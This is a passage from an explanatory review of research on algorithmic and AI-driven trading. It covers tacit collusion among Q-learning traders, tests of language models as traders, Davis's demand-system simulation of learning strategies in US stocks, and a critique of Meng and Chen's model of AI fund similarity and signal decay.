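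In this work, the traders who used the algorithms earned more than they would have under competition. Meng and Chen, whose model predicts that AI removes alpha, nevertheless cite it as evidence that AI systems end up "further compressing returns". With little noise, these profits came almost entirely from the investors who look only at the price. With a lot of noise, those investors lost 88 per period and the noise traders lost 20.

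### Punishment after a large price move

The algorithms hold back for different reasons in different markets. When there is very little noise and many investors look only at the price, the algorithms learn behavior that works like a threat.

To show this, Dou and colleagues waited until the algorithms had finished learning and then moved the price against them with an unexpected random order. An order 0.25% of the size of a normal informed order had no effect. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made both algorithms trade more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount, and a little more aggressively than usual in the period after that. In another test, they forced one algorithm to trade more for a single period. It gained at the other's expense, but then both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the table of situations,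 so that neither algorithm could react to it, the extra profit disappeared.

The algorithms learn to hold back without reasoning about each other. Early on, when orders are mostly random, large orders do well. Both algorithms then favor large orders, which lowers profits and the scores they assign to those orders. By occasionally experimenting, they learn that small orders do better after a moderate price move. Small orders also produce moderate price moves, so the same situation recurs and the habit strengthens. After a big price move, large orders still have the highest score, so the algorithms return to them for a while.

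Punishment can restrain traders only if the price reveals how much a rival traded. In the main low-noise experiment, random orders were typically less than a thousandth of the size of an informed order. By the model's numbers, punishment was the main source of restraint only while random orders stayed below about 3% of that size, and real markets are presumably much noisier than the experiment.

Punishment also fails if few investors look only at the price, however little noise there is. The market maker then tries to infer the asset's value from the orders, and informed traders respond by keeping their orders small relative to the noise. Tran and Yu (2026) calculate in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that when one of two cartel members deviates in such a market, total orders typically change by only a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. A trader who punished changes that small would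 often punish when no one had deviated.

### Bad luck that the algorithms don't correct

In noisier markets, the algorithms place smaller orders because of an error in how they learn. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 9. After a lucky run, the algorithm might score the large order at 12. It then keeps choosing that order, and further results bring the score back towards 10. After an unlucky run, the score might be 8. The algorithm then chooses the small order and rarely tries the large one again, so the large order's score stays too low. Large orders lose more money when random trades push the price the wrong way, so they are the most likely to get a lasting low score.

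Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". When they forced one algorithm to trade more in a noisy market, it earned more and its rival didn't react, but it went back to its smaller order in the next period. The weight the algorithms put on future profits also made almost no difference, as one would expect if they weren't deterring each other.

Whether this is collusion is debatable. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to using the word when there is no agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behavior instead: traders earn more than they would by competing, and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. They accept that biased learning may not count as collusion under the stricter definition in earlier work on pricing algorithms.

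Tran and Yu found the same bias in an algorithm that had no rival. The algorithm, which gave each new result a weight of 15% and counted only current profit, traded roughly a third less than it should have. A lone trader loses money by making this mistake, but when two traders make it, each also benefits from the other's mistake, and together they can earn more than if both had learned correctly.

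They also tested a remedy in which the algorithm, after each period, updates the scores of all its possible orders, including the ones it didn't send, using what each would have earned. In their noisy market, ordinary Q-learning had moved order sizes 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. With the new rule, the algorithms traded slightly more than the competitive level.

Dou and colleagues note that such methods require a trader to know how the market works, and that a wrong model can mislead the trader. But a fund can notice that its orders are too small without a perfect model. In Tran and Yu's market, a trader using ordinary Q-learning could gain about 22% of a period's competitive profit by trading more for one period, and the rival never retaliated. Biased learning is therefore a weak basis for lasting profits if even one fund can correct the bias.

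### Other algorithms and language models

Tran and Yu also repeated the low-noise experiment. When one trader stopped holding back, its rival responded in all five sets of runs, significantly in three. But the response was too weak to make this unprofitable, and the trader still gained about 1% of a period's profit. This partly confirms the original result, since Dou and colleagues claim only that their algorithms come close to an equilibrium. The evidence of punishment is stronger for algorithms that set prices than for those that trade. Tran and Yu also tested two Q-learning algorithms that priced competing products. When one cut its price, the other cut its own by 1.3 times as much, and the first lost profit as a result.

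Learning algorithms other than Q-learning also show restraint. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) links it to memory in algorithms that use neural networks to execute large orders. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites a study by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers, also using neural networks, set wider spreads between buying and selling prices than the competitive level.

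But more capable algorithms may not learn to hold back. Goldstein (2026), in a presentation at a European Central Bank forum, described later work with Dou and Ji on algorithms that plan ahead. These algorithms traded aggressively together and created a bubble, then sold in a coordinated way, which caused a crash-like reversal. This resembles the overshooting in the previous section more than restraint.

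Tran and Yu also tested language models as traders, telling them how the market works and asking them to maximize total profit. None punished a rival unless instructed to, and their profits were at or below the competitive level. GPT-5.5 traded the competitive amount. GPT-5.4-nano, when allowed to reason, ordered about half of what it would order alone, however many rivals it had. In the example at the start of this section, a lone trader would buy 6,000 shares. Half of that is 3,000, which is what each trader would buy in a cartel of two or in competition among three.

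Training gave similar results. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by having it trade repeatedly against copies of itself. It learned to order exactly the number its instructions gave as the asset's value. In one market this earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about what a cartel would earn, but the model traded the same way with no rival present. They also trained the model against a program that punished large orders, and it learned to hold back. Two copies of it then traded almost like a cartel, although neither would have punished the other for ordering more. These models were small and trained only briefly, so larger ones may learn to punish.

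### More traders and outsiders

If price impact is linear, a cartel always leaves half the mispricing in place, as a single fund would. Competing traders leave less of it as their number grows, so holding back makes a bigger difference in a larger group.

| Informed traders | Extra profit from acting as a cartel | Mispricing left by competition | Mispricing left by a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 33% | 50% |
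| 5 | 80% | 17% | 50% |
| 9 | 178% | 10% | 50% |
| 20 | 451% | 5% | 50% |

The temptation grows at the same rate. With nine traders, one who breaks ranks earns 178% more than the cartel profit for one period.

Dou and colleagues ran their experiment with two to nine algorithms. In noisy markets, the algorithms captured a smaller share of the possible extra profit as their number rose. With little noise, the share fell from four algorithms onwards. Prices also became more accurate and the market more liquid. But the possible extra profit was larger with more algorithms, so a smaller share of it could still be a larger gain. Nine algorithms that captured only a tenth of it would earn 18% more than under competition, a bigger gain than the two algorithms made in the main experiment.

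However, the number of traders is fixed in each experiment, so these results don't show what would happen if the profits attracted outsiders. Suppose both traders in the two-trader example hold back and buy 3,000 shares each. An outsider with the same information would earn the most by also buying 3,000, which would reduce the mispricing from $6 to $3 and each original trader's profit from $18,000 to $9,000. Three competing traders would get the same result, so a single outsider removes the whole benefit of restraint. Punishing the outsider by trading more would reduce the original traders' profits further in the short term.

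Learning traders could keep holding back if outsiders can't get the information they trade on. Dou and colleagues argue that few investors can extract such information, even from public data. The restraint could also last if the newcomers make the same mistakes. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a market can function despite naive traders if their errors are independent, but perhaps not if they train on similar data or run the same model.

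### The time it takes to learn

The algorithms in Dou and colleagues' experiments needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second, day and night, that would take between about eight months and 1,600 years. Real markets would change long before most of these algorithms had finished learning.

Dou and colleagues reply that funds train their algorithms in simulated markets before using them. But in the experiment, the two algorithms learned by trading against each other. Rival funds that train separately would have to simulate one another's algorithms, and might simulate them wrongly. This is a bigger problem for punishment, which depends on how the rival reacts, than for biased learning, which an algorithm can acquire while training alone.

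## A market model in which learning strategies manage up to a quarter of all stocks

Davis built a model of the whole US stock market from records of institutions' actual holdings, whereas the simulations in the previous section had a few traders and one invented asset. The model calculates what prices would have been from 1990 to 2020 if one of the thirteen published strategies had managed part of those institutions' money. Even when the strategy manages a quarter of all the money in the market, most of the mispricing remains, and one type of strategy makes it much larger. The figures below come from the September 2024 draft. The *Review of Financial Studies* published the paper in 2025, with the same conclusion about elasticity in the abstract.

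### Solving for prices

A *demand system* can estimate what would happen if a strategy managed a quarter of the market. A test on historical prices can't show this, because prices would have been different. The system has an equation for each investor that gives how much of each stock the investor wants at any price. The economist then looks for the prices at which all investors together want exactly the shares that exist. In Rational Reminder's *Episode 212*, the economist Ralph Koijen says the aim is to find out how prices respond when one group's holdings shift, for example when money moves from active to passive funds or a central bank buys assets on a large scale.

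Koijen and Motohiro Yogo published a demand system for US stocks in 2019. In their equation, the fraction of its money that an investor puts into a company is proportional to a power of the company's market value. That fraction can never be negative, so the equation can't describe a strategy that sells short. Davis replaced it with

w = b₀ + b₁(P/A) + b₂ log P

Here w is the fraction of the investor's money in the company, P is the company's market value and A is the value of all stocks together. The term b₀ covers everything that doesn't depend on the current price, such as profitability. An index fund has a b₁ of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its w is always the company's share of the market. An investor who puts less money into a company as it gets more expensive has a negative b₂. The elasticity is

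1 − b₁P/(wA) − b₂/w

Suppose all stocks are worth $1,000 billion and one company is worth $10 billion. Index funds manage half the money. Value funds manage the other half and want to invest 1% − 0.8% × log(P/10) of their money in the company, where P is its market value in billions of dollars. At the current price, each group holds $5 billion of the company's stock, and the elasticity of demand is 0 for the index funds and 1.8 for the value funds.

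Learning strategies now take over a tenth of each group's money and want to put 3% − 1.5% × log(P/10) of it into the company. At the old price they would want $3 billion worth and the others $9 billion, which is more than exists. The price therefore has to satisfy

0.45P + 4.5 − 3.6 log(P/10) + 3 − 1.5 log(P/10) = P

and the solution is about $11.97 billion. The index funds now hold $5.39 billion, the value funds $3.85 billion and the strategies $2.73 billion. The model does this calculation for every stock in every month.

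### Estimating how institutions respond to prices

US institutions report their shareholdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. Davis used these reports from 1984 to 2020 and assigned the remaining shares to an imaginary investor called the household. The reports leave out short positions, so the household's holdings include them.

Each institution has its own equation every quarter, but institutions with fewer than 500 holdings share one with similar institutions. The equations are hard to estimate because prices and demand affect each other. If many funds hold a lot of an expensive stock, they may not mind the high price, or their own buying may have raised it.

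Koijen and Yogo dealt with this by looking for price differences unrelated to an institution's own opinion of a stock. Most institutions choose from a limited list of companies that hardly changes from year to year. If it spread its money evenly, a $10 billion fund with 100 companies on its list would put $100 million into each, while a fund of the same size with 2,000 companies would put in only $5 million. For each stock, the method adds up these hypothetical amounts over all the other institutions. Stocks with a high total tend to be more expensive because more money is available to buy them. The method then measures how much less of these stocks an institution chooses to hold.

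One more assumption was necessary. In its simplest form, the equation gave an elasticity of almost 1,000 for the smallest companies and less than 1 for the largest, merely because log P changes equally for both when the price rises by 1%. Davis therefore made the log term larger for companies with a higher accounting value, and tried several versions. The one that fitted the holdings best gave an average elasticity of 0.81, which is within the range of published estimates. In the typical case it explained 47% of the variation in an institution's portfolio weights, compared with 7% for an equation like Koijen and Yogo's. Nearly all the improvement came from the largest fifth of companies. (Koijen and Yogo's equation was designed to fit the logarithms of the weights, so the comparison is unkind to it.)

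### Thirty years with a strategy in the market

The experiment starts in January 1990 and repeats four steps:

1. The strategy fits its rule to all returns up to the previous period.
2. It receives a share θ of all the money in the market, and the other investors keep the rest.
3. The model solves for the price of every stock.
4. The new prices give new returns, which the strategy uses the next time it fits its rule.

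The strategy's share of the money, θ, takes eight values from 0.01% to 25%. Testing thirteen strategies at each value makes 104 runs. Within a run, θ stays the same every month, however badly the strategy has done. Each company's number of shares, dividends and accounts keep their historical values.

The money belongs to many small investors who all follow the same strategy and ignore the effect of their combined trading on prices, so the experiment assumes extreme crowding. It also assumes no trading costs. The large investor in Jensen and colleagues' study, who planned trades around price impact, would behave quite differently.

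### The change in elasticity

In every run, the strategy changed the market's average elasticity by at most 0.2, and usually by much less. The autoencoder raised it slightly, and a strategy based on Fama and French's three factors lowered it slightly.

An increase of 0.2 from a starting elasticity of 0.81 would matter. If outsiders buy 10% of a company, the price rises by about 12.3% at an elasticity of 0.81 and by 9.9% at 1.01. But even the largest change is smaller than the strategies' own elasticities would suggest. If a strategy with an elasticity of 2.6, the average of the thirteen, held a quarter of every company, the market's elasticity would rise by 0.45, to about 0.25 × 2.6 + 0.75 × 0.81 = 1.26.

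Part of the explanation is probably that the strategies don't hold a quarter of every company. Most of them weight stocks by their rank on the predictors, so a giant company and a tiny one with the same ranks get similar amounts of money. Suppose a strategy with 25% of all the money spread it evenly over 3,481 stocks, the average number in the sample. It would own less than 0.4% of a company that makes up 2% of the market. For each of the smallest companies, which make up less than 0.00003% of the market apiece, it would have to invest more than 250 times the company's value.

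The reported average weights companies by market value, so it mainly describes stocks in which the strategies own very small stakes. It is good evidence that such strategies would do little to stabilise the prices of the largest companies, but weak evidence about small companies, whose prices they could affect far more.

### Testing whether all alphas are zero

Elasticity measures how prices respond to new trades, but it does not show whether the mispricing has gone. To test this, Davis built 62 portfolios from the simulated returns, one for each predictor. The book-to-market portfolio, for example, buys stocks with a high ratio and sells those with a low one. The test covers February 2010 to January 2020, when the strategy has already been in the market for twenty years.

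With 62 portfolios, a few will have large alphas by luck. A test that Gibbons, Ross and Shanken published in 1989, known as the *GRS test*, asks whether the alphas taken together are too large to be luck. It compares the best Sharpe ratio an investor could have earned from the benchmark alone, S₀, with the best one from the benchmark and the test portfolios combined, S₁. The statistic is

((T − N − K)/N) × (S₁² − S₀²)/(1 + S₀²)

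where T is the number of months, N is the number of test portfolios and K is the number of factors in the benchmark. If every true alpha is zero, the statistic averages about 1.

This allowance for luck has to be large because, with 120 months and 62 portfolios to choose from, the best combination in hindsight would have a yearly Sharpe ratio of nearly 4 even if no portfolio had any alpha.

In a market without the strategies, the test easily rejects the hypothesis that alphas are zero. The thresholds that Davis reports imply a statistic of about 10 against the market benchmark, where about 1.5 is enough for significance at the 5% level. Davis gives the results as log ratios, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new statistic to the original. A log ratio of about −1.9, a fall of 85%, would make the alphas undetectable. The statistic depends on squared alphas, so the alphas would have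 to shrink by roughly 60% to produce that fall.

The test measures the mispricing left in the market, not the strategy's profit. It also treats positive and negative alphas alike, so if a strategy buys a group of underpriced stocks until they are equally overpriced, the statistic stays about the same.

### Results for each strategy

The log ratio stayed above −0.95, half of −1.9, throughout this decade with each of four benchmarks: the market alone; Fama and French's three factors; those three plus profitability, investment and momentum; and the four-factor model of Hou, Xue and Zhang. The table gives results for eight of the strategies against the market benchmark.

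| Strategy | θ = 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.073 |
| Neural network | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.015 | −0.087 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | −0.087 | −0.040 | 0.007 | 0.006 | −0.086 |
| Decision trees (Bryzgalova, Pelger and Zhu) | −0.141 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.005 | −0.155 |
| Linear rule (Brandt, Santa-Clara and Valkanov) | −0.096 | −0.045 | 0.058 | 0.116 | 0.325 |
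| Linear rule with shrinkage (Kozak, Nagel and Santosh) | 0.066 | −0.088 | −0.271 | 0.737 | −0.030 |
| Four-factor model (Hou, Xue and Zhang) | −0.059 | −0.061 | −0.014 | −0.081 | 0.040 |
| Equal weights (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal) | −0.062 | 0.889 | 1.921 | 2.516 | 2.433 |

The ratio's largest fall in the 104 runs against the market benchmark was 0.434, for another linear rule with shrinkage. That would correspond to alphas about a fifth smaller. The ratio rose in 57 of the 104 runs, although Davis writes that it rose in a minority of cases. Most of these rises were tiny. Among changes of more than 0.05, there were 29 falls and 16 rises.

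The strategies earned alphas of 9% to 51% a year against the market on historical prices, before costs, but they did little to remove mispricing when they managed substantial amounts of money.

Low elasticity may be part of the reason alpha survived in these runs, but the table suggests that the strategies may also have traded too little to affect prices much. Four very different strategies, from an autoencoder to a random forest, all have a log ratio of exactly 0.007 at a capital share of 1%, and they stay close together at 10%. If their choice of stocks had moved prices much, their results should differ. The runs do have in common that the other investors lost the same amount of money. Before trading, each strategy scales its positions so that its volatility matches the market's, and violent price swings in tiny companies could have made those positions very small. This explanation is a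 guess.

The results also don't change steadily with capital. The linear rule with shrinkage doubled the statistic when it managed 10% of the market but lowered it slightly at 25%. The other linear rule had its largest effect at the smallest share, 0.01%. A strategy that small could still own a tenth of some of the tiniest companies, and the 62 test portfolios weight companies by rank, so tiny companies count as much as large ones. This might explain some of the erratic results, but it also means the test provides little evidence about stocks in which a large fund could invest.

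A few values can't be right. One strategy has a log ratio of 46.05 against the six-factor benchmark, which would mean the statistic had grown by a factor of 100 billion billion. The calculation probably failed because some portfolios had become almost identical. In the previous decade, 2000 to 2010, one run gave a log ratio of −1.643 against the market benchmark, close to the threshold, but it also gave 67.9 against the three-factor benchmark, so it is a weak exception.

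### The strategy that made mispricing larger

The test statistic rose elevenfold when the equally weighted strategy managed a quarter of the market. If all the alphas grew in proportion, that increase would make them more than three times as large. The effect was smaller against benchmarks with more factors, but the statistic nearly tripled even against the six factors. The effect also appears in the previous decade, and at capital shares as low as 0.1%.

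This strategy puts the same amount of money into each of the 62 predictor portfolios. It buys a portfolio if its average past return was positive and sells it short if the average was negative. A predictor that has lost most of its return therefore gets as much money as before. A rule fitted to maximize the Sharpe ratio would move money away from it.

This strategy has a larger effect than the others because its standing positions are larger and it gives them up more slowly. It holds a position until the average return over the whole record changes sign, which can take many years, and its early purchases raise that average by pushing up the prices of the stocks it owns. Its sensitivity to prices does not explain the difference, since its own elasticity, 2.2, is the same as that of the neural network, whose presence changed almost nothing.

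The result supports the view that shared trading can enlarge mispricing. But equal weighting is about the crudest way to learn from past returns. Apart from scattered results such as the linear rule's, the experiment gives no sign that the more sophisticated methods also enlarge mispricing.

### Letting capital follow returns

A strategy that loses money wouldn't keep a quarter of the market for thirty years. In a second set of runs, Davis let investors respond to performance, using a simple version of Berk and Green's idea that money follows past returns. In words, the rule is

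next month's share = this month's share × (1 + 0.38m + r)

where r is the strategy's latest monthly return and m is its average monthly return over the past year, leaving out the latest month. The 0.38 comes from a regression on 5.5 million monthly observations of mutual funds, in which past returns explained only 0.2% of the variation in flows. The share can't rise by more than 1 percentage point of the market in a month.

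If m is 1% and r is 2%, a strategy with 5% of the market grows to about 5.12%. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the 1, and taken literally it would cut the share to 0.12% after a good month. This looks like a misprint rather than an error in the program, because the four-factor strategy started one run with 0.01% of the market and averaged 0.17% in the last decade, which the printed formula would allow only with implausibly high monthly returns.

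Most strategies ended up with almost none of the market. Of the thirteen that started with 25% of it, none averaged more than 0.06% between 2010 and 2020. Only the equally weighted strategy averaged more than 1%, and only in the runs where it started with 5% or 10%. It still roughly quadrupled the test statistic in those two runs. Market elasticity changed by at most about 0.01 in all the runs with changing capital.

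Davis concludes that the runs with fixed shares exaggerate what the strategies would do to the market. Under the rule that lets shares shrink, a strategy's share can fall from 25% to 0.06% only through near-total losses and the withdrawals investors make in response. So the strategies apparently went broke even though the market still contained plenty of mispricing for them to exploit. A fund therefore shouldn't expect to earn the alpha that persists in this model.

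One run seems to contradict the main result, but it is poor evidence that capital removes alpha. When Brandt, Santa-Clara and Valkanov's linear rule started with 5% of the market, its log ratio against the three-factor benchmark was −2.041, so the test no longer detected any alpha. But by then the strategy averaged only 0.01% of the market. The same run gave log ratios of 0.03 against the market benchmark and −0.917 against the six-factor one, and it would be odd for a strategy to remove all the alpha that three factors can't explain and leave plenty that six can't explain.

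### Investors who adjust to the strategies

The experiment assumes that the other investors keep their old rules while a new type of trader comes to manage up to a quarter of the market. But people may change their behavior when conditions change, a general objection that economists call the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas.

Davis replies that the simulated market stays close to the real one, so other investors have little reason to change. If alpha had disappeared, some of them might have stopped looking for it and bought index funds, but most of it remained. The argument is partly circular, because alpha might have disappeared if the others had been free to react, though the assumption and the result are consistent. The argument is weaker for the equally weighted strategy, which leaves the market far from where it started and should attract others to trade against it.

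Other investors might also respond more strongly to prices than their holdings suggest. Koijen and Yogo's method relies on price differences that last for years, while many of the thirteen strategies trade on price changes from the past month. Davis therefore doubled the elasticity of all other investors to about 1.6, the top of the published range, and repeated the experiment. In this run, the strategies tended to lower the market's elasticity, by up to 0.17, because they were often less sensitive to price than the investors they replaced.

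More responsive rivals did not reliably reduce the mispricing, and most of the alpha remained in these runs as well. The three-factor strategy with 1% of the market reached −2.122 against the three-factor benchmark, but only −0.224 against the market. At the other extreme, the linear rule with 25% of the market nearly quadrupled the statistic, compared with an increase of only 38% in the main experiment.

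The reactions that Haddad and colleagues measured would make the changes in elasticity even smaller. An earlier draft of their paper, which Davis cites, estimated that investors lower their own elasticity by 3 when the market's rises by 1. If a new strategy would raise the market's elasticity by d without any reaction, and x is the rise after everyone has adjusted, then

x = d − 3x

and x is a quarter of d. The largest change in the main experiment, 0.2, would shrink to 0.05. The version of their paper discussed in the first section implies that a third of the change remains, or about 0.07.

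This reaction strengthens the claim that learning strategies hardly change the market's elasticity, but it is weaker evidence that alpha would survive. Haddad and colleagues describe how strongly investors respond to a price change, while the strategies in the experiment affect prices mostly through the positions they hold. Other investors could learn which stocks the strategies have made too expensive and sell them short, and neither model includes that kind of learning.

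### Feedback that the model leaves out

The model requires every investor, including the strategies, to want less of a company's stock as its price rises. Without this requirement, a stock might have several possible prices or none. Some of the thirteen strategies buy more when the price goes up, so this behavior is removed before the experiment starts.

It also seems to weaken trend following in another way. Predictors that don't depend on the current price keep their historical values, and momentum is one of them because it leaves out the latest month's return. A strategy that buys past winners would therefore buy the stocks that rose in reality, whether or not they rose in the simulated market, so its purchases couldn't create new winners for it to buy. The slower feedback through refitting remains, and the equally weighted strategy shows that it can be powerful. But the experiment is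 a poor test of whether momentum trading by learning strategies would push prices too far.

In the model, each stock's price also depends only on demand for that stock. In the example at the start of this section, investors who found the company too expensive at $11.97 billion didn't look for a cheaper competitor. Real investors do, and their purchases would spread part of the price rise to similar companies. The alphas of whole groups of stocks might then change in ways the model doesn't capture.

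Finally, each run contains only one type of strategy. The effects could be quite different if thirteen strategies together managed a quarter of the market. If their trades mostly differed, some would buy what others sold, and their combined effect on prices would be smaller than in these runs. Together they might also find mispricing that each one misses alone. The single-strategy runs would be a fair guide if the strategies mostly held the same stocks.

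## How similar machine-learning strategies are to one another

Ten funds that trade alike move prices as one large fund would. If their trades have nothing in common, each can earn as much as it would alone. Davis's market model contained only one strategy at a time, so we can't use it to judge which case is closer to reality.

Suppose each of ten funds has a strategy with an alpha of 6%, and every $1 billion the fund trades lowers that alpha by 1 point. Every $1 billion that a rival trades lowers it by r points. If all ten run the same strategy, r is 1, and if their trades are unrelated, r is 0. The earlier formula for funds that trade at different times, α/(2 + s(N−1)), applies here too, with r in place of s, the share of price impact that lasts. For ten funds it gives

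net alpha = 6/(2 + 9r)

| Overlap between rivals' trades (r) | Each fund trades | Together they trade | Net alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.55 billion | $5.5 billion | 0.55% |
| 0.5 | $0.92 billion | $9.2 billion | 0.92% |
| 0.25 | $1.4 billion | $14 billion | 1.4% |
| 0 | $3 billion | $30 billion | 3% |

So the same number of funds can keep half of their alpha or less than a tenth of it, depending on r.

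### Data, forecasts, holdings and trades

Funds can be similar in their data, forecasts, holdings or trades, and similarity in one doesn't guarantee similarity in the next. Two funds with the same price data may disagree about a stock that has just risen 10%, because one forecasts next week's return and expects a dip, while the other forecasts next year's and expects a further rise. Two funds with the same forecasts may hold different stocks because one of them is too large to buy small companies. And two funds may each own $50 million of a stock after one bought $20 million of it and the other sold $20 million, so their trades cancel even though their holdings are identical.

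*Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) argues for watching the trades that funds have in common, rather than whether they use the same kind of model, because only trades move prices. A neural network and a decision tree can produce the same order. Holdings still matter when funds have to raise cash, because they then sell what they own.

Researchers mostly study holdings, since US institutions have to report them. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*. It multiplies two funds' weights in each stock, adds up the results, and divides the total by the square root of each fund's sum of squared weights. For funds that don't short stocks, it runs from 0 (no stocks in common) to 1 (identical proportions).

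Cosine similarity can overstate how alike two funds are. In a market of four companies of equal size, one fund might put 35% of its money into the first company, 15% into the second and 25% into each of the others, while a second fund swaps the 35% and the 15%. Their cosine similarity is 0.85, although they have made exactly opposite bets relative to the market. Subtracting the market's 25% from every weight changes the similarity to −1. *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (2026), which covers the filings of 1,556 managers from 2013 to 2025, uses both versions. It also repeats them without the ten largest securities, because a few giant companies that nearly everyone owns could otherwise make funds look alike.

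### Meng and Chen's half-life model

Meng and Chen argue that AI makes funds more alike and that signals therefore wear out faster. They measure this by a signal's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its initial excess return:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the signal's natural decay rate per month, not the capital share as in Davis's model, and δ is the extra decay that AI funds cause. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012, so the half-life without AI is ln 2/θ, or about 58 months. A half-life of 18 months requires a total decay rate of 0.0385, so δ has to be about 0.0265.

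In their calibration, Meng and Chen take the 18-month figure from the decay of recent signals and use it to calculate δ. The abstract presents the figure as something the model implies, but because it is an input, it can't be evidence that the model is right.

They write the extra decay as

δ = Nφρa/λ

where N is the number of institutions, φ is the fraction that use AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, a is how aggressively they trade, and λ is price impact. If everything except φ stays fixed, and δ is 0.0265 when 70% of institutions use AI, the half-lives are as follows.

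| Institutions using AI | Half-life of a signal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 58 months |
| 10% | 44 months |
| 20% | 35 months |
| 60% | 20 months |
| 70% | 18 months |
| 100% | 14 months |

In Meng and Chen's model, the first tenth of institutions to adopt AI shortens the half-life of signals by 14 months, while the step from 60% to 70% shortens it by only 2. They correctly call this curve convex, but they write that each new adopter shortens the life of signals "at an increasing rate". A falling convex curve flattens out, so each new adopter shortens it by less. If the model were right, most of the shortening would already have happened. They also say that the half-life approaches zero when every institution uses AI and all their signals are identical, but their formula gives about 9 months if price impact is constant.

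The position of λ is also odd, because a larger price impact makes the signal fade more slowly in the formula. Trading removes mispricing by moving the price, so for a given amount of trading, a larger impact should make the signal fade faster. Meng and Chen justify the formula by saying that orders move prices further when λ is low, which contradicts their definition of λ as price impact. Even if funds place smaller orders when impact is high, which would be a better defence, the two effects would cancel, because the price movement is the order multiplied by λ. The cost of trading dropped out of the N-fund formula α/(N+1) in the same way.

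Meng and Chen test cases where λ rises, falls and stays the same as AI spreads, and signals decay faster with more AI in all three. But this doesn't show whether they should divide by λ at all. In their main version, λ falls as AI spreads, so dividing by it makes δ grow faster and faster, while multiplying by it would make δ grow more and more slowly.

The treatment of ρ matters most for the question of similarity. In the model, each AI fund observes the true signal plus an error, and ρ determines how much of the error is common to all of them. The funds' combined order is then proportional to

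true signal + ρ × shared error

The funds correct the mispricing by trading on the true signal, and ρ doesn't multiply that part of their trading. If their errors were unrelated, the errors would cancel out and the combined order would target only the mispricing. Yet δ would be zero, which in the formula means the funds wouldn't erode the signal at all. The claim that similar errors speed up the decay of alpha therefore doesn't follow from the model's assumptions. A single ρ can't represent both the competition that removes alpha when funds are right about the same stocks and the new mispricing they create when they are wrong about the same stocks.

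### The reported rise in portfolio similarity

Meng and Chen simulated institutions' portfolios from 2013 to 2024, matching statistical properties of real filings and controlling how much AI adoption varied. The average cosine similarity of these artificial portfolios rose by 42%, from 0.21 to 0.30. It rose by 58% among institutions that had adopted AI and by 19% among the rest. Because the portfolios are artificial, the larger rise among adopters illustrates Meng and Chen's theory but doesn't test it. The same applies to their finding that the returns of AI funds became more alike. They acknowledge that calibrated simulations can't establish a causal link.

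A count of words in real company filings shows that terms related to AI became more than 50 times as common between 2013 and 2024. All of the 50 largest institutions now mention AI, up from about a quarter in 2016. But a company can mention AI without using it to trade, and companies that do trade with it can use it in different ways.

They also give three reasons to expect strategies to converge. The best data are available to everyone. An analyst who fails with a standard method is less likely to be blamed than one who fails with an unusual one. AI systems that scan new research can copy a discovery within days. These reasons are plausible, but their importance depends on how many different portfolios people can build from the same data.

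### Thirteen strategies from one dataset

Davis built most of the thirteen strategies from the same 62 predictors, and the rest from a few of those predictors. If sharing data made the strategies alike, an investor who already ran one would gain little by adding another. The table shows the yearly alphas of five strategies from 1990 to 2020, before trading costs, with a different benchmark in each column.

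| Strategy | Market | Autoencoder | Linear rule with shrinkage | Linear rule | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 50.9% | – | 28.6% | 31.2% | 41.9% | 49.2% |
| Linear rule with shrinkage (Kozak, Nagel and Santosh) | 37.0% | 6.8% | – | 6.8% | 25.1% | 38.1% |
| Linear rule (Brandt, Santa-Clara and Valkanov) | 32.9% | 3.8% | −0.2% | – | 20.2% | 34.1% |
| Neural network | 20.6% | 6.6% | 6.8% | 6.9% | – | 18.4% |
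| Random forest | 9.3% | 9.3% | 17.6% | 16.4% | 3.0% | – |

The thirteen strategies have an average alpha of 22.5% against the market and 17.7% against one another. In 135 of the 156 pairings, the alpha is positive and statistically significant at the 5% level. The main exceptions are pairings of similar strategies, such as the two linear rules, and pairings in which a much stronger strategy makes the other redundant.

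Correlations are a better guide than alphas to how similar two strategies are, because a very profitable strategy can keep a high alpha even if it moves closely with the benchmark. Davis scaled all the strategies to the same volatility, so their correlations can be recovered from the reported alphas and Sharpe ratios. The correlations average about 0.23 over the 78 pairs and range from −0.37 to 0.9, with the highest between the two linear rules. Among the four strategies that use neural networks or decision trees, the average is 0.26.

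If N strategies have an average correlation of c, they spread risk as well as this many unrelated ones:

N/(1 + (N − 1)c)

For Davis's strategies, this is 13/(1 + 12 × 0.23), or about 3.5. If real funds' trades overlapped as little as these returns do, r in the ten-fund example would be 0.23, and the funds would keep a net alpha of about 1.5%.

The strategies also respond differently to price changes. All else equal, many of them buy more of a stock whose price fell over the past month, but one of the decision-tree strategies and a model by Kelly, Pruitt and Su hold less of it. These strategies might therefore trade with each other after a price fall, rather than all buying or all selling.

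This is good evidence that strategies built on the same data need not be alike, but the strategies of real funds may be more alike than published ones. Funds can use whatever works, even if it isn't new enough for an academic to publish. Trading costs may also narrow the range of strategies that funds can use. If several large funds favoured value and quality, as the cost-conscious investor in Jensen and colleagues' study did, they would be more alike than Davis's strategies, which ignore costs.

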